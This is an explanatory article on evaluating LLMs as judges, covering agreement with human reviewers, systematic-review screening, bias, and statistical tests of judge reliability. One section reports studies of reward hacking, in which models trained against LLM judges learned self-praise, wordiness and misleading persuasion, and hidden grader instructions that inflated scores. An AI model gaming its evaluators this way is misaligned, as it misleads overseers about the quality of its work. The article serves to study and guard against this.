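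Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria. In HealthBench, clinicians wrote separate criteria for each case, such as naming a certain drug and its dose, and the judge only had to mark each one as met or not met. The five judges in the Rwanda study had the harder task of determining what a good answer would contain. All five models date from 2025, and newer models or a prompt with Rwandan treatment guidelines might do better.

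Legal reasoning is also hard to rate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 reason about 22 European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression. Three senior law students and three LLM judges compared each step of its reasoning with the Court's and rated how comprehensive it was. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works for scales, was 0.41 among the judges and only 0.09 among the students. But the judges' scores correlated at just 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but can't replace people.

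The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, and 87% of the time their scores were within a point of each other. As with the shortlisted grant proposals, such a narrow range pushes measures of agreement towards zero. If the students' scores have a reliability of 0.09, a fourth student's scores should correlate at only about 0.14 with the average of the other three, by the same calculation that gave 0.72 for a fourth fact-checker. All three judges did better than that, although 0.14 is probably too low because alpha counts a difference in harshness as disagreement and a correlation doesn't. So the judges may have done about as well as another law student would.

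The judges also matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a required step was present at all, but this agreement means little because nearly every step was present.

Tiwari's experiment gives a clearer case of judges that are consistent and wrong. Nine people scored 300 short answers from a very small language model, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high. The judges were two small models that run on a local computer. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, and LLaMA's were 23 points too high on average. The people disagreed too little to explain these errors.

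An LLM judge can sometimes agree well with people on broad ratings. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators when it rated summaries of medical records. The study used a scoring guide that researchers had already validated with human raters.

### Screening studies for systematic reviews

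People and models can do the same job in abstract screening, so their miss rates can be compared directly. Single human screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, while the median reviewer missed 5% in the studies collected by Waffenschmidt and colleagues.

The best result for a model comes from otto-SR, a system that screens studies and extracts their data. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews. The reference labels were the decisions the original reviewers made after reading the full texts. Otto-SR missed 3.3% of the relevant studies, while graduate-level researchers missed 18.3%, and both wrongly kept about 2% of the irrelevant ones. On twelve further reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. According to the UBC Wiki, the system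 uses GPT-4.1 for screening and its developers hadn't released it as of 2026, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

Other results are much worse. Huotala and colleagues ran two newer models on 34,528 papers from 24 reviews in software engineering. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 53% of the relevant papers and Qwen 3.6 Plus missed 48%. GPT-4o, an older model, had missed 34%. On a smaller sample, eight new models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did only slightly better overall than seven old ones.

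The miss rate depended more on the review than on the model. Pooled across models, it was 18% for the easiest review and 85% for the hardest. Some criteria concern things that abstracts seldom mention, such as where a paper appeared, so the model lacks the information it needs, like a judge without the transcript. Huotala and colleagues removed such criteria and clarified others for seven difficult reviews, but this helped only slightly. They didn't measure how many papers a fresh human screener would have missed. The reference labels were the reviewers' own decisions, so if those were inconsistent, even a perfect screener would seem to miss papers.

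Most other studies lie between these extremes:

- *TiAb Review Plugin (2026)* cites a meta-analysis of 15 LLM screeners that together missed 19% of relevant studies, with a 95% interval from 8% to 38%.
- In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, three models missed between none and 23% at the abstract stage, depending on the model and the review.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports misses of 32.5% and 20% for two models that its reviewers ran on their own computers.
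- In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening (2026)*, a model with extra training on one particular review missed 8.8%.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how people and a model screened the same 1,131 records for a review of what people's gaze means to others, a topic where relevance is often debatable. The lead reviewer screened all the records alone, four trained assistants divided them among themselves, and GPT-5.4 screened them in 12 batches. Any record a screener marked "unclear" stayed in. The lead reviewer, the assistants as a group and GPT-5.4 each missed about one in six of the 316 studies that later proved eligible.

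The table also shows what happens when two screenings are combined and a record stays in if either one keeps it.

| Screening | Eligible studies missed, of 316 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 54 | 17.1% |
| Assistants | 56 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 17.4% |
| Lead reviewer and assistants | 6 | 1.9% |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8% |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 20 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 run twice | 40 | 12.7% |

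If misses were independent, both members of any pair would miss the same nine or ten studies. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 shared almost exactly that many misses, but the assistants and GPT-5.4 shared twice as many. Running GPT-5.4 a second time helped least. The two runs had an error correlation of 0.68, even though their decisions differed on 8.3% of the records.

Two features of the study make these pairs look better than they are. Nobody read the full text of a record unless at least one of four screenings had kept it, so studies that all four missed don't appear in the counts. The lead reviewer also made every final decision about eligibility, which probably favours that reviewer's own screening.

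The same model, GPT-5.4, did much worse when it received all the records at once, missing 33% of the eligible studies. Figalová and colleagues caution that other details differed too, but either way, a miss rate measured with one procedure can't be assumed to hold when the same model is used differently.

Models can also catch human mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening (2026)* describes relevant studies that the human screeners wrongly rejected and recovered only because a model flagged them.

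### Order, length and family ties

A judge comparing two answers may favour the one shown first or the one shown second. To measure this bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer exactly half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal the bias, because Qwen almost always gave the same verdict again.

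The simplest remedy for order bias is to ask the judge in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves some pairs undecided. When the order changed, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. *Judging the Judges* (Shi et al., 2025) found that order bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. Order presumably matters most when the answers are about equally good, which is also when people most want a judge's help.

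The evidence on whether LLM judges favour longer answers is contradictory. In the Rwandan study, each standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.2 for both clinicians and GPT-5, but by 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini, despite the instruction to ignore length. Longer answers may be better, but the clinicians' factor should already reflect that. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (always below 0.011), though they warn that this result comes from a single prompt for comparing pairs. The correlation is also oddly low, because good answers are often longer and a judge that recognises them should show some correlation.

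Style may bias LLM judges more than length or order does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured style bias between 0.76 and 0.92 in five judges, while order bias was at most 0.04.

A judge may also favour texts from its own model family. Williams and colleagues found that the odds of a higher score were 1.66 times as high when Gemini rated answers from a Gemini model, and 1.23 times as high when GPT-5 rated answers from OpenAI's models. The clinicians favoured other clinicians' answers more strongly, with odds 2.65 times as high. Their preference may have been justified, but nobody independently established which answers were best.

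Judges seem to favor models from their own family less when the question is narrow. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 found refusals in replies from OpenAI's models only one percentage point more often than Claude did. Awuni and colleagues found that judges choosing the better of two replies favored their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the text, even when that model is from another family. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found that verdicts on French medical answers were sensitive to which model had written the answers.

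### When one judge is as good as one reviewer

One LLM judge can already do the work of one competent reviewer when the question is narrow and the judge has all the information it needs. For example, it can recognise a refusal, or check a claim against a transcript if someone has decided how much exaggeration to tolerate. The best recent models can also tell a correct solution from an incorrect one in most cases. These comparisons didn't include texts written to fool the judge, which would be harder to assess.

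How well an LLM screens abstracts varies from review to review. A model that misses 3% of relevant studies under one set of criteria may miss half under another, so an organisation should first test it on a few hundred records that people have already screened carefully.

An LLM judge can't yet safely replace human reviewers when a good verdict depends on knowledge that isn't in the prompt. Unlike the LLM judges, the Rwandan clinicians could recognise demographic bias from experience. There is too little evidence to say whether an LLM judge can replace reviewers of legal reasoning. A better test would use cases that vary more in quality, so that the human scores vary more too.

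Even when an LLM judge misses no more than a person does, how well it works as a substitute may depend on which reviewer it replaces. In the gaze review, replacing the assistants with GPT-5.4 would have raised the number of missed studies from 6 to 9, while replacing the lead reviewer would have raised it to 20.

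## When the text is written to win approval

A judge's miss rate depends on which bad texts it is tested on. Suppose a judge checks health leaflets, and misses 2% of those with a wrong figure and 60% of those that leave out a warning. If 95% of the bad leaflets have a wrong figure and 5% leave out a warning, the judge misses 4.9% of the bad leaflets overall. But a writer who is paid only for accepted leaflets may drift towards the faults that the judge misses, perhaps without noticing. If half of that writer's bad leaflets leave out a warning and the other half have a wrong figure, the judge misses 31% of the writer's bad leaflets.

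### Honest mistakes, rewarded habits and deceit

An honest author's mistakes don't depend on the reviewer, so a miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes should roughly apply. After a rejection, an honest author also looks for the fault, which tends to improve the next version.

The leaflet writer may mean no harm, but keeps whatever habits won approval last time, including some that worked because the judge overlooked something. AI developers automate this process in *reinforcement learning*, where a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Training therefore also reinforces any mistakes the judge gives credit for.

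A writer who sets out to deceive can choose a fault the judge is bad at finding, so the miss rate to plan for is 60% from the first leaflet on. It may be higher for a kind of fault that no tester thought of. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of hiding instructions to the grader in a document. The scores from most of the frontier models tested barely changed, but an older small model inflated scores by nearly 20 percentage points.

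### Fifty attempts at a judge that passes 2%

If a judge passes 2% of bad texts and judges each version of a text independently, the probability that at least one of *n* bad versions passes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 64% for 50 versions. The table compares this with the chance that a good text never passes, if the judge rejects 5% of good texts.

| Attempts allowed | A bad text gets through | A good text never gets through |
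|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 64% | under 0.01% |

Under these assumptions, a limit of three attempts does almost no harm to honest authors. But in practice, a judge that rejects a good text once will often reject it again, so authors also need a way to appeal to a person.

Verdicts on bad texts aren't independent either. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers in one mathematics collection fooled at least six of eight LLM judges, so the chance of fooling a judge depends heavily on the particular answer. Suppose one bad text in ten has a 20% chance of passing at each attempt and the other nine have none. The judge still passes 2% on average, but 50 attempts with the same text now produce at least one pass only 10% of the time. Rewording the same flawed argument works less often than the formula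 suggests. An author who writes a new argument each time comes closer to the 64%.

Explaining rejections has the opposite effect, because an author can use the explanation to remove the objection without fixing the fault. If each explained rejection raised the chance of passing by, say, one percentage point, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes would be 49% instead of 18%. But honest authors need explanations, so a reasonable compromise is to name definite faults, such as a reference that doesn't exist, and withhold scores and remarks about style, which help more with winning approval than with correcting the text.

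*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated a conference where authors revised rejected papers using comments from LLM reviewers. The reviewers had accepted all of the original LLM-written papers after two rounds of revision, but still hadn't accepted 5% of the human-written ones after five. The acceptances alone can't show whether the LLM-written papers had become good or merely hard for an LLM to object to.

### A fresh reviewer for the final version

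Suppose an author makes 50 independent attempts, and a person who has seen none of them then reads the accepted version. If this reader misses 30% of bad texts, this second check lowers the chance that a bad text gets through from 64% to 19%.

This works only if the fresh reviewer's rejection is final. If the author can try again, they are writing for the reviewer as well as for the judge. Each version has a 0.6% chance of passing both, so the chance that at least one of 50 versions passes both is 26%.

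Running the same judge twice isn't equivalent to using two independent reviewers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations by one model raised its accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%.

It is better to judge a text with a different model from the one that guided its revision, but how much better is unclear. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revised 30 papers over several rounds, guided by an AI reviewer whose average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. A second AI reviewer, which had given no feedback, also scored the revisions higher, and *AppliedScientist* treats this as evidence that the papers really improved. The second reviewer's scores do make it less likely that the system had only learned the first reviewer's quirks. But taking each paper's best round inflates the first reviewer's gain, and the second reviewer may share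 some of the first's quirks. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and at only 0.15 with human scores, so human readers would have been a more convincing check.

### Why late acceptances are worse

Resubmission also changes which texts the judge accepts. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 problems. Its attempts are right 80% of the time on the 50 easy problems and never right on the 50 hard ones. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones.

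With one attempt per problem, the judge accepts about 37 answers, of which 1.2 (3%) are wrong. If the system can try each problem up to 50 times, stopping when an answer passes, the judge accepts about 82, of which 32 (39%) are wrong.

Iyengar shows that if the attempts at a problem are independent, the chance that an accepted answer is right doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Extra attempts make accepted answers less reliable overall because the easy problems soon drop out, and nearly every answer the judge accepts after that is to a hard problem.

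*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern. A model wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the official one. Three mathematicians with PhDs then judged 300 accepted solutions without knowing how many attempts each problem had taken. Two LLM judges assessed larger samples.

| When a solution first passed | Faulty, according to mathematicians | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
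|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts 1–2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| Attempts 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| Attempts 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The top row probably makes early acceptances look worse than they are, because Rao and colleagues left out the easiest problems, where the first two solutions both passed. Many of the faulty solutions reached the right number by a lucky guess or an invalid argument. The LLM judges' reports showed the same trend, but they included at most about half as many faults as the mathematicians found.

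Choosing the best of several candidates raises the same difficulty. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges picked the one sound piece of work less often when it appeared with four to seven flawed ones than when it appeared with only one. Some drop is unavoidable, because each extra flawed candidate is another that the judge could wrongly prefer.

### More convincing without being more correct

The clearest evidence about training for approval comes from judges with a known weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a superficial feature such as self-praise. In six of eight training runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training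 with the plain judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Models learned to exploit a feature sooner when it already tended to accompany good answers, which presumably also makes the problem harder to spot.

Ordinary judges have weaknesses that nobody planted. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that played no part in the training, grade answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, Claude's scores fell more than 21 points from their peak. Harsher grading alone would explain why Claude's scores were lower but not why they fell, although Claude's own errors may have changed as the answers did. Scoring each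 training step on a random half of the criteria reduced the fall on science questions to about 16 points.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model learned to get credit for when GPT-4o mini was the training judge. On answers from before training, 10% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts in medicine and 20% in science were wrongly favourable, judged against a panel of three leading models. Among the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly marked as met during training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. These shares exclude criteria the judge had already credited, so they aren't comparable with the 10% and 20%, but the rise is worrying. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

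A stronger judge still can't make up for a bad checklist. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when grading with the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when grading without it. The trained answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. It's much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could be wrong, and about 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded an answer for including something.

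Whether the same training fools people is less settled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on scores meant to imitate human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a story and 18 points on programming tasks.

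In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report a serious flaw in the story experiment. The software cut the stories so short that the model had too little text to work out the answers to more than 85% of the questions, and the automatic scorer never received the stories. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, so those results remain open. I think the story results most naturally suggest that training rewards plausibility when the scorer can't check the facts, and can reward accuracy when it can.

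Later work is consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language studied, including weasel words and unverified claims.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that worked best also made the models less accurate, but the UK AI Security Institute cautions that this doesn't mean false claims persuade better than true ones. Persuasive models give more information, and they may run out of reliable facts. Similarly, the models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained wrote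 longer answers with more claims and more false ones.

### Why a person and a model make a good pair

Models and people overlook different things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 criteria that LLM judges had wrongly credited. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, in 35% it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted the right topic instead of the right claim. A model can make these mistakes as easily on the first page as on the last, whereas people miss faults because they get tired, stop expecting them or run out of time.

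Human and AI reviewers also have different strengths. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant points, but more of what they said was wrong. A person who checks a model's objections can benefit from its thoroughness without accepting its errors.

Pairing a person with an LLM judge is more useful when the author has been writing to win the judge's approval. The person sees only versions that the judge has passed, so the remaining faults tend to be ones the judge overlooks. Those faults weren't selected to fool people, so a person may still catch them. A second model is more likely to miss them too. No pairing helps with a fault that deceives every reviewer.

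Polished writing can still sway both human reviewers and LLM judges. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more of a model's answers, right or wrong, when an explanation came with them. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was especially high when the explanation only argued in favour, and lowest when it gave points for and against. An editor could therefore ask for the best case against a text along with the text. Human reviewers should also form an opinion before seeing the LLM judge's verdict, to avoid anchoring on it.

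### Checks that ignore style

Better wording can't make a missing source exist or a failing program run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much this matters when there are many attempts. A small model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem in a set, and a checker picked one.

| Checker | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | 77% |
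| Same program with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53% |
| Same program with 30% of verdicts flipped | 29% |
| Program that checks only the format | 21% |

The exact check found a right answer whenever at least one of the 32 attempts was right, so more attempts could only help. Checking the format was no better than picking at random.

However, an exact check covers only what it tests. Rao and colleagues' program compared final answers correctly but let through hundreds of broken arguments. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, caps a judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the sources the agent retrieved. This catches an answer with no connection to its sources, but not a false sentence that uses their words. A stricter check would find the source passage for each claim and compare the figures, names and dates in the two.

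Provenance, the record of where a text came from, is also independent of how well the text reads. It can include who wrote the text, what data it rests on and how many earlier versions failed. The number of failures is easy to log and can matter a great deal. In the example with 100 problems, an answer that passes on the first attempt is wrong 3% of the time, while one that passes on the fifth is wrong 82%.

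## Testing whether an LLM judge is reliable enough

These calculations depend on the judge's miss rate, which an organisation has to measure on its own kind of text. That measurement can be no more accurate than the reference labels it uses.

### Who decides the right answers

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the analysis that Spurthi Tallam cited, reviewed 284 conference papers in which people assessed long machine-written texts. The papers most often took their reference labels from three annotators (people who label texts), and next most often from two. Only about half of the papers included the annotators' instructions, and about 30% explained how they settled disagreements, most often by majority vote. None had calculated in advance how many texts it needed. Papers that used their labels to test LLM judges were not obviously better.

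Labelling is hard even for trained annotators. Mei and colleagues trained theirs for three weeks, but on yes-or-no questions about what a paper reported, the annotators matched the lead authors' answers only 81% of the time, a kappa of 0.51.

Majority votes can produce inaccurate labels when faults are rare. Suppose three annotators label 1,000 texts, of which 20 are bad. Each annotator misses 20% of the bad texts and rejects 5% of the good ones, and their mistakes are independent. The majority then rejects about 18 of the 20 bad texts and about 7 of the 980 good ones. A perfect judge would accept those 7 good texts and so appear to miss 28% of the 25 texts labelled bad.

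For definite faults, checking each objection works better than voting. In the same example, at least one annotator objects to about 160 texts, including nearly all of the 20 bad ones. If someone then checks whether each reported fault is really there, the labels come out almost entirely right after about 160 short checks.

Matters of judgement need a different procedure, because the annotators may disagree for good reasons. Tallam, in Hindustan Times, suggests finding out why they disagree before settling anything:

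- If one annotator overlooked a date, correct the label.
- If the written standard forgot to mention deadlines, change the standard and recheck the texts labelled under the old one.
- If the question put to a chatbot was too vague to answer, the right reply was to ask for clarification, and the label should reflect that.
- If the annotators disagree about priorities, such as whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund straight away, the organisation has to decide. A contractor's annotators shouldn't settle its refund policy by majority vote.

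Annotators also need to work without seeing any model's verdict. Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make the crowdworkers faster, but made them more confident and moved their answers towards the model's. The model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels.

None of these precautions helps if every annotator has the same mistaken belief, for example about the notice period for tenants. When an outside fact can settle a label, it is worth checking that fact, at least for a sample of the labels.

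### The alternative annotator test

Often there is no correct answer to look up, as when people judge whether a reply is supportive or a summary reads well. An organisation can then ask whether the LLM judge agrees with a group of people about as well as one of them agrees with the rest. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test that answers this question with a yes or no.

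1. At least three people label the same random sample of texts, and so does the judge. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 texts are usually enough.
2. Set one annotator aside. For each text, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the absent annotator. Whoever has the larger share is closer to the group on that text. (For numerical scores, the test compares distances from the others' scores instead.)
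3. Calculate two *advantage probabilities*. The judge's is the share of texts on which it was at least as close to the group as the annotator was, and the annotator's is the share on which the annotator was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's advantage probability is greater than the annotator's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
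5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of annotators against whom the judge passed. If it is at least one half, the judge may replace a human annotator.

With three annotators and only two possible labels, the comparison is always tied on a text where the remaining two annotators disagree, because any label matches exactly one of them. The result therefore depends on the texts where those two agree.

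The test in step 4 is a paired t-test. Give each text a value *d* of −1 if the judge was closer, +1 if the annotator was closer and 0 for a tie. If *d̄* is the average of these values, *s* their standard deviation and *n* the number of texts, then

- *t* = (*d̄* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

A strongly negative *t* favours the judge.

Suppose that on 100 texts the judge is closer on 14, the annotator is closer on 10 and the other 76 are ties. The judge's advantage probability is 0.90 and the annotator's is 0.86, so *d̄* is −0.04. The standard deviation is 0.49, which makes the denominator 0.049. With ε = 0.15, *t* is (−0.04 − 0.15) / 0.049, or about −3.9. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the judge if the judge were worse by the full allowance, and here it is about 1 in 10,000.

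If the 14 and the 10 are swapped, the annotator is slightly better than the judge. Then *d̄* is +0.04 and *t* is about −2.2, with a p-value of 1.4%. A judge slightly worse than the annotator can therefore still pass.

Whether a judge beats one annotator also depends on its results against the others. Running several tests gives a bad judge several chances to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. With three annotators, the limits are 0.9% for the smallest p-value, 1.8% for the next and 2.7% for the largest. The largest p-value within its limit counts as a win, and so does every smaller one. A judge that gets 1.4% against all three annotators therefore beats all three. If it gets 1.4% against one and clearly loses to the other two, it beats none, because 1.4% is then the smallest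 p-value and is above the 0.9% limit.

### What the cost allowance permits

The result of this test depends heavily on the allowance, ε. With ε = 0, even the judge that was closer more often would fail, with a *t* of −0.8. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators, such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. When they varied ε for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. An organisation should therefore choose ε before it sees any results.

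The allowance is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money. But organisations tend to hire experts where mistakes are expensive, so the recommended values make the test most lenient where leniency may do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues do say that the cost of mistakes can justify a different value.

A larger sample doesn't make the test stricter. With 10,000 texts and ε = 0.15, a judge can pass even if the annotators are ahead by 14 texts in every 100, because the sample is large enough to show that the gap is under 15 in 100.

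To rank several judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's advantage probability over all annotators. This average is the chance that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. Ties count in the judge's favour, so a high score is less impressive than it sounds. The slightly worse judge in the example still scores 0.86.

The average advantage probability is useful when each annotator labels only a few texts. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate ten pairs of texts each. That was too few for a separate t-test on each annotator, so the winning rate was uninformative and the study reported the average instead.

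### Which models passed

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, eight of the datasets had at least one model that passed, and this rose to nine when the researchers also tried other ways of prompting. No model passed on the expert preferences in MT-Bench.

The results also differed between questions about the same texts. In a dataset of replies to queer teenagers asking for support, five of the six models passed when judging whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed when judging whether it was complete. A judge that answers several questions therefore needs a separate test for each.

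Newer models show the same unevenness. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) applied a related test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and with the best prompt for each combination they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. All the text judges passed on a dataset about sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about persuasion.

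### How a judge that approves everything can pass

Suppose only 2 of the 100 texts are bad, and all three annotators label every text correctly. A judge that approves every text without reading it ties with each annotator on the 98 good texts and loses on the 2 bad ones. So *d̄* is 0.02, well inside the allowance.

| Judge, tested on 100 texts | Judge closer | Annotator closer | Ties | *t* at ε = 0.15 |
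|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than the annotator | 14 | 10 | 76 | −3.9 |
| Slightly worse than the annotator | 10 | 14 | 76 | −2.2 |
| Approves everything, 2 bad texts | 0 | 2 | 98 | −9.2 |

The useless judge beats all three annotators and gets the most convincing result in the table.

Something similar happened in one of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used. Experts had rated whether summaries were consistent with the original article, and 89% of their scores were a 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models, gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries and beat every annotator, while the other five models beat none. Yet Mistral's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.10, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 for the other five.

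Calderon and colleagues propose fixing this with *inverse probability weighting*, which weights each text by one divided by the share of texts with the same majority label. In the example, each bad text gets a weight of 50 and each good one about 1.02, so the 2 bad texts together count as much as the 98 good ones. The judge that approves everything now has an advantage probability of 0.5, compared with 1 for the annotator. This gap is far larger than the allowance, so the judge fails.

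Weighting exposes a judge that never objects, but it adds no evidence about bad texts. The effective sample size here is less than eight texts, because the two bad ones carry so much of the weight. A judge that misses half of all bad texts would still catch both one time in four. To measure a low miss rate, the organisation needs many more bad texts.

### How many bad texts a test needs

Suppose a judge catches all *n* bad texts in a test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

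- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If a judge misses none of *n* known bad texts, its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 60 bad texts, and below 1% takes 300. The approximation is too rough for the two bad texts in the previous example, but the exact equation gives 78%, so a judge that caught both could still miss three out of four bad texts.

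If the judge misses some of the bad texts, it can still meet the limit, but only on a larger test.

| Misses in the test | Miss rate is below about | Bad texts needed for a 5% limit | Bad texts needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 60 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 95 | 474 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 126 | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 155 | 775 |

The organisation has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it keeps adding texts until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

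Three hundred bad texts is a minimum, and many good judges will fail a test of that size. A judge with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of catching all 300. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. An organisation that expects its judge to be only somewhat better than the limit should use a larger test that allows a few misses.

The rule applies separately to each kind of fault. The judge of health leaflets often overlooked missing warnings, and a test on 300 leaflets with wrong figures would not reveal this. If the 1% limit has to hold for both faults, the test needs 300 leaflets with each.

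### Collecting and planting bad texts

Waiting for bad texts to appear is slow. At a base rate of 2%, people would have to read 15,000 texts to encounter 300 bad ones, and they would overlook some of those. An organisation can instead start with faults it already knows about from corrections, complaints, rejected drafts and withdrawn documents. These faults are real, but the files include only faults that somebody noticed, so any kind that always goes unnoticed will be missing.

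Planting faults fills some of the gaps, as the BMJ's editors did when they tested their reviewers. One workable procedure goes like this:

1. Choose ordinary texts that careful readers have already checked.
2. Change one thing in each, such as a dose, a date, a "not" or a missing warning, and record what changed and where.
3. Have a second person confirm that the change really makes the text bad. Changing "about 50" to "about 51" may not.
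4. Mix the altered texts with unaltered ones, so that the test also measures false alarms.

Planted faults have an advantage over annotators' labels because the tester knows the fault is there even if every reader would overlook it. But they may be easier to spot than natural faults. For example, a wrong figure that contradicts the next sentence is easier to find than one the author used consistently throughout the text. The organisation can check this by comparing the judge's miss rates on planted and natural faults of the same kind.

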